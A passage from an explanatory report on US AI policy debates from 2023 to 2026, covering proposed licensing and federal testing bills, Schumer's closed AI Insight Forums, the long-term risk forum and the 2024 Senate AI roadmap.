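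Both of Ossoff's options have drawbacks. If a law covers only the current leaders, a model that needs a licence one year may not need one the next, even though it is just as dangerous. If the level is fixed, more developers will reach it as training gets cheaper, including the small ones that supporters of licensing wanted to exempt. A threshold set at GPT-4's abilities in 2023 would now cover many models that anyone can download.

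Computing power is easier to measure than ability, which is why Altman had suggested it in May as the simplest test. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used this test to require reports, not licences, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A small model good at designing viruses would fall far below that threshold, so the order set one a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

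### Proposals since 2023

Congress had not passed Blumenthal's proposed law by the end of 2023. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the outline as a proposal that has not been enacted. Its entry, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, is based on a September 2024 copy of the outline.

Altman, the best-known supporter of licensing in the industry, then stopped supporting it. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, Cruz, who now chaired the committee, asked him how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe and create a heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

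It is fair to say Altman reversed his position, although Cruz's question was leading and the system he described sounded much broader than a licence for a few frontier models. Altman's 2023 plan was also a form of prior approval, and in June 2026 he still opposed requiring approval before release. Competition with China, a main theme of the 2025 hearing, may explain part of the change. OpenAI also had a growing business to protect.

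Hawley and Blumenthal continued their effort but split their outline into smaller bills. In July 2025, Hawley's office announced one of them, a bill on personal data and creative works that takes up the idea of private lawsuits.

Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from September 2025, is closer to licensing. It would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy information about a system before deploying it, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office. The department would test systems for loss of control and potential use as a weapon, and companies that refused to take part would face penalties, as MacKenzie explains in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

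Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) called this an approval system in its headline. That is close, since a company could not sell an advanced model without joining the programme, but it would only have to take part, while a licence would normally also require a satisfactory result. The bill also gives the work to an existing department instead of a new body. Hawley had warned in 2023 that industries end up controlling their regulators, so his support for mandatory federal testing is a notable shift, though he has continued to argue for lawsuits as well.

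Other proposals have relied on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Department of Commerce. MeriTalk reported that a nearly 300-page proposal by Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, would make CAISI permanent in law. A bipartisan draft that two House members released in June 2026 would do the same. Shapero and Nazzaro described that draft in The Hill's newsletter, *House drops 300-page AI framework draft*.

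Under the House draft, CAISI would license independent organisations to audit AI companies, but the companies themselves would not need a licence. CAISI's security standards would be voluntary, but the larger frontier developers would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report certain safety incidents soon after they happen. The draft would also override state rules on developing models for three years, though states could still regulate how people use AI.

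This avoids some of the problems that troubled senators in 2023. No official would decide whether a company could release a model, so the government could not delay a small developer's release or favour a large one's. But officials also could not stop a release that an auditor thought unsafe. Hartzog's warning about audits applies more strongly here than to the Blumenthal-Hawley outline, which made audits one condition of a licence.

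The House members said their text was meant to start a conversation and was not a "final product". It has not become law, and neither have the Hawley-Blumenthal bills, which will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027. As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a company to have a licence to develop or release an AI model.

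## Schumer's AI Insight Forums and the dispute over closed meetings

Schumer thought that hearings like the one with Altman would take too long to produce good policy. He argued this at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on 21 June 2023, five weeks after Altman testified. He proposed a set of aims for AI legislation, called the SAFE Innovation framework, and a series of meetings with experts, called the AI Insight Forums.

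### Schumer's plan

SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability, according to the CSIS (2023) transcript. Security meant keeping AI away from hostile actors and protecting workers whose jobs it might replace. Accountability meant limiting practices such as biased hiring or exploiting people with addictions, and making sure creators were credited and paid. Foundations mostly meant democracy, and Schumer feared that fabricated footage of candidates could discredit elections as early as 2024. He put innovation ahead of all of these as the "North Star".

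Schumer thought explainability might be the greatest challenge. He wanted companies to tell users, in simple terms, why a system had produced an answer and where the answer came from. But he didn't want to make companies reveal their algorithms, and he acknowledged that even experts can't always explain the results, so he was proposing a requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet. The rest of the framework was just as open, with goals and questions but no penalties or regulator. The outline that Blumenthal and Hawley published that September at least specified who would enforce it.

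Schumer complained that senators at hearings each ask questions for five minutes, often on different issues, and that AI will have changed by the time Congress acts. In the forums, experts who disagreed would sit around a table and do "years of work in a matter of months". The May hearing partly supports his complaint, since senators jumped from song lyrics to drones to polling places. But Schumer also said that committees would remain the main drivers of AI policy. Forums could help senators learn faster, but they did nothing to get a bill through committee or onto the floor.

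### How the forums worked

Schumer hosted the forums with two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. They invited 15 to 22 guests to each forum, including executives, academics, union leaders and civil rights advocates. Any senator could attend, but only the four hosts could ask questions, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Working Group’s AI Policy Roadmap Calls for $32B Funding Boost*. Reporters and the public could not attend. Schumer's office released guest lists and opening remarks, and many guests released written statements, but the Senate did not publish transcripts.

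The first forum was a general introduction. The other eight covered innovation, the workforce, "high impact" uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risks, and national security. The fullest public account is Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023). Miller interviewed guests after most of the meetings for the news site Tech Policy Press.

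Klar's late August story on the guest list, The Hill's *Musk, tech CEOs to attend Schumer’s AI Senate forum* (2023), credited Axios with breaking the news. Klar noted that the press would be shut out and that Schumer's office had promised an official summary. The story named seven current or former technology executives but nobody from the labour, civil rights and creative groups that were also coming. Klar's newsletter of 8 September also named only executives. This emphasis roughly matched the attendance, since Miller estimated that about 60 per cent of the guests at the first forum were public figures from well-known technology companies.

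### The first forum and the raised hands

On 13 September 2023, more than 60 senators came to hear 22 guests, among them Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Bill Gates. The Associated Press story *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reports that each guest had three minutes to speak on any topic before Schumer and Rounds led a discussion. Musk and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, spoke about threats to human existence. Deborah Raji, who studied algorithmic bias at Berkeley and was the only academic there, tried to draw attention to harms already happening.

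Schumer told reporters afterwards that he had asked the guests whether government should have any role in regulating AI. "Every single person raised their hands," he said, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. This became the best-known fact about the forum, but the Associated Press, The Hill and Tech Policy Press all attributed it to Schumer, so their reports do not independently confirm it. It is probably true, since more than 80 people could have contradicted him.

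Even so, the raised hands settled very little, because Schumer's question was easy to agree on. Guests could raise a hand whether they wanted a licensing agency or only wanted regulators to enforce existing law. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, told the room he opposed the licences that other companies favoured. Some guests wanted a new agency, while others preferred to rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards. Young, one of the hosts, wanted to make sure that "we don't act more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require". The witnesses in May had also all wanted some regulation, but they disagreed as soon as Graham asked them about an agency.

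The Hill's main report on the day, *Tech CEOs, senators talk risks of AI, need for ‘safeguards’* (2023), quoted Schumer on the raised hands but added that guests had not reached a clear consensus on how to regulate AI or which agency should do it. The archived copy credits Mychael Schnell as a contributor but has no byline, so it is unclear whether Klar wrote it.

The report depended on what people chose to tell reporters. Zuckerberg's and Pichai's remarks came from copies their spokespeople released, while Musk and several senators spoke to the press. None of the quotations came from the labour or civil rights guests. The report also wrongly said that senators "universally" found the forum useful. Miller recorded that Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent".

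### From "one person" to $32 billion

Claims about what guests agreed on were hard to check, as Schumer's statements about a $32 billion figure show. After the first forum, he said that "one person" had called for $32 billion to support ambitious AI research. Klar and Shapero reported in *Schumer touts bipartisan support for AI regulation* that after the second forum, on 24 October, he described $32 billion as the minimum anyone had discussed and said that even Republicans in the room agreed. Their item in The Hill's newsletter did not name or quote any of those Republicans.

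The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had created, proposed the figure in 2021, before the forums began. Schmidt had chaired that commission and attended the first forum, so he may have been the "one person", though Schumer did not say. Guests at the second forum told Miller that the industry representatives had focused on research funding, which supports Schumer's general account but not his claim about how widely people accepted the amount.

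Some of the later forums were more detailed. At the seventh, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wanted a federal right for people to control copies of their voice and likeness. The Motion Picture Association wanted stronger free speech protections before it would support a bill creating that right. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposed allowing models that people can't interpret in high-stakes decisions only when no interpretable model is equally accurate. Her proposal was much closer to a workable law than Schumer's general call for explainability.

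### The "doomsday" forum

The eighth forum, on the morning of 6 December, covered long-term risks and what Schumer called doomsday scenarios. Apart from the hosts, the only senators who attended any of it were Democrats Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California. The 17 guests included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, and several people who thought the danger was exaggerated.

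Schumer began by giving each guest 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)". "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that artificial general intelligence turns out disastrously for humanity. One guest called this exercise "kind of surreal" in Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*. Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but would not give his own number.

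Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI. He put the chance in double digits and told Miller that the exact figure mattered little because any chance that high was unacceptable. Russell rejected the question, saying the threat was "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people can still choose what to build. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that often opposes new technology rules, compared the risk to other unproven ones, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

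Guests also argued about whether to focus on artificial general intelligence. Okezue Bell, president of the advocacy group Fidutam, said several speakers thought addressing present harms would help prevent later ones, because discrimination and disinformation might grow into much larger dangers. The second hour was for solutions, but Russell complained that nobody claimed to know how to control such systems, while many denied there was any risk.

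Russell also said that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. This would be an important finding if readers could check it, but they have no transcript that would let them compare each answer with the guest's employer. Schumer told Axios only that some unnamed guests had been less alarmed than he expected. Russell had signed the March letter calling for a pause, so he had a position of his own to defend.

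### The case for and against closed doors

Schumer said guests had spoken "unvarnished". Cory Booker said the hosts had wanted to "create an environment where people were feeling comfortable to speak", according to Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum*. Mike Capps, an AI executive and guest at the seventh forum, told Fortune (2023) that the senators who came were trying to learn and that nobody was looking for a "partisan zinger TV moment".

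Warren and Hawley both objected, for somewhat different reasons. Warren was willing to hear from executives but thought billionaires who wanted to lobby Congress should do it in public. She also told the Washington Examiner that senators can ask tough questions at a hearing, sometimes under oath, and "none of that is in this setup" (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, 2023). Hawley objected to the guest list as well as the secrecy. He refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech" and said executives would advise Congress on how to help them make more money. He also noted that companies supported regulation in general but resisted specific proposals.

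John Kennedy doubted that senators could learn much from three-minute speeches. Blumenthal said the forum was not designed to produce legislation, and he hoped every executive there would testify under oath before his subcommittee. But he defended private conversations with companies and had met Microsoft's president before questioning him in public. Dick Durbin generally preferred open meetings but thought an informal closed one was "not a bad step, at this moment".

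Other senators saw no problem. Bernie Sanders, a frequent critic of large corporations, thought an exchange of ideas was fine. Ted Cruz called Warren's objection odd, because senators could listen to everyone and still make up their own minds. Young challenged the critics to name people who should have been on the list. Rounds pointed out that the guests competed with one another and disagreed.

Hawley's criticism of the guest list fits some forums better than others. By Miller's count, 44 of the 108 guests at the first six forums came from industry and nearly 40 from civil society. Five of the 15 guests at the workforce forum led or represented unions. The national security forum was much more lopsided. Most of its 21 guests came from technology and defence companies or had military backgrounds, and the list included only two civil liberties groups and one union.

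Some evidence suggests that the format encouraged frankness. People at the fourth forum told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, spoke at length about catching child predators and identifying Russian soldiers. A labour leader replied that others had used the technology to watch workers and unmask protesters. Witnesses at a hearing mostly answer senators and seldom argue with each other. But this frankness came from seating opponents around a table, which the Senate could also have done in public.

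The benefits of closing the forums are harder to show than the drawbacks. Meta and Google released Zuckerberg's and Pichai's remarks from the first forum, and Krishna repeated there what IBM had told senators in May. Guests may have made franker comments that never became public. But candour doesn't explain why other senators couldn't ask questions, since Schumer could have allowed that and still kept the cameras away. Altman asked for licensing at a public hearing, so anyone can compare that request with his later opposition to approval before release. The public can't check most of what he and the other guests said at the forum against their later positions.

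### The May 2024 roadmap

The four hosts published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving the U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as the Senate AI roadmap. Richards (2024) at the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, counted more than 80 recommendations in the 31-page document. In most of them, the hosts asked committees to consider an issue or measure, and the roadmap did not propose specific legislation. The Washington Times (2024) listed protecting children online, a testing framework for self-driving vehicles, and a possible ban on uses such as social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour.

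The senators were more definite about money: they wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence. News reports were confusing on this point. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press story (Jalonick, 2024, *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*) spread the sum over three years, or less than $11 billion a year. In *What's included in Schumer's AI roadmap*, Klar and Shapero (2024) traced the figure to the national security commission but wrote of "$32 billion in funding by 2026", so readers could not tell whether it was a total or an annual rate.

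Klar and Shapero were right in their main judgement, though, that the roadmap seemed to "sidestep" calls for new laws to regulate AI. The next day they led with the critics in The Hill's *How advocates reacted to Schumer's AI 'roadmap'* (2024). Maya Wiley, a civil rights leader who had been a guest at the first forum, said the roadmap's focus on innovation and industry overshadowed real harms. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said she had mostly read "send to committee to consider" in the roadmap.

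People worried about catastrophe were disappointed too. The Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) said, "The roadmap has no destination." Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) pointed out that the roadmap did not mention extinction. The roadmap did ask committees to deal with "potential long-term risk scenarios", according to Michigan Public (2024), so it still covered the subject of the eighth forum, but in milder language.

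Schumer replied that leaving the details to committees had always been the plan. "We're not kicking the ball down the road," he said, and he expected some bipartisan bills to pass before the end of the year. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, wrote that committees might need the help because AI cuts across their areas of responsibility and they often lack the flexibility to deal with it. Richards welcomed the roadmap because many of its recommendations matched what the Chamber already wanted, including funding for a national AI research resource that would give researchers access to computing power and data.

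Schumer's defence fairly describes how the Senate works, and he had said much the same in June 2023. But he had also justified the forums by saying ordinary procedure was too slow. Eleven months later, the roadmap returned the work to the committees with few decisions made.

The same day, the Senate Rules Committee approved two bills on AI in elections, one of Schumer's highest priorities, but the votes split along party lines. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, opposed the proposed ban on deceptive AI content about federal candidates. Schumer later urged committee chairs to send more AI bills to the floor, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*.

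Both election bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, as did a bill to put the national AI research resource into law. Congress had not approved the $32 billion a year either. Rounds had expected to use the annual defence bill to pass AI provisions, and some did pass that way.

The roadmap's recommendation on sexual deepfakes is the one that most clearly matches a later law. It asked committees to address deepfakes made without the subject's consent. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the bill. By the time it became law, Republicans controlled the Senate and Schumer was no longer majority leader.
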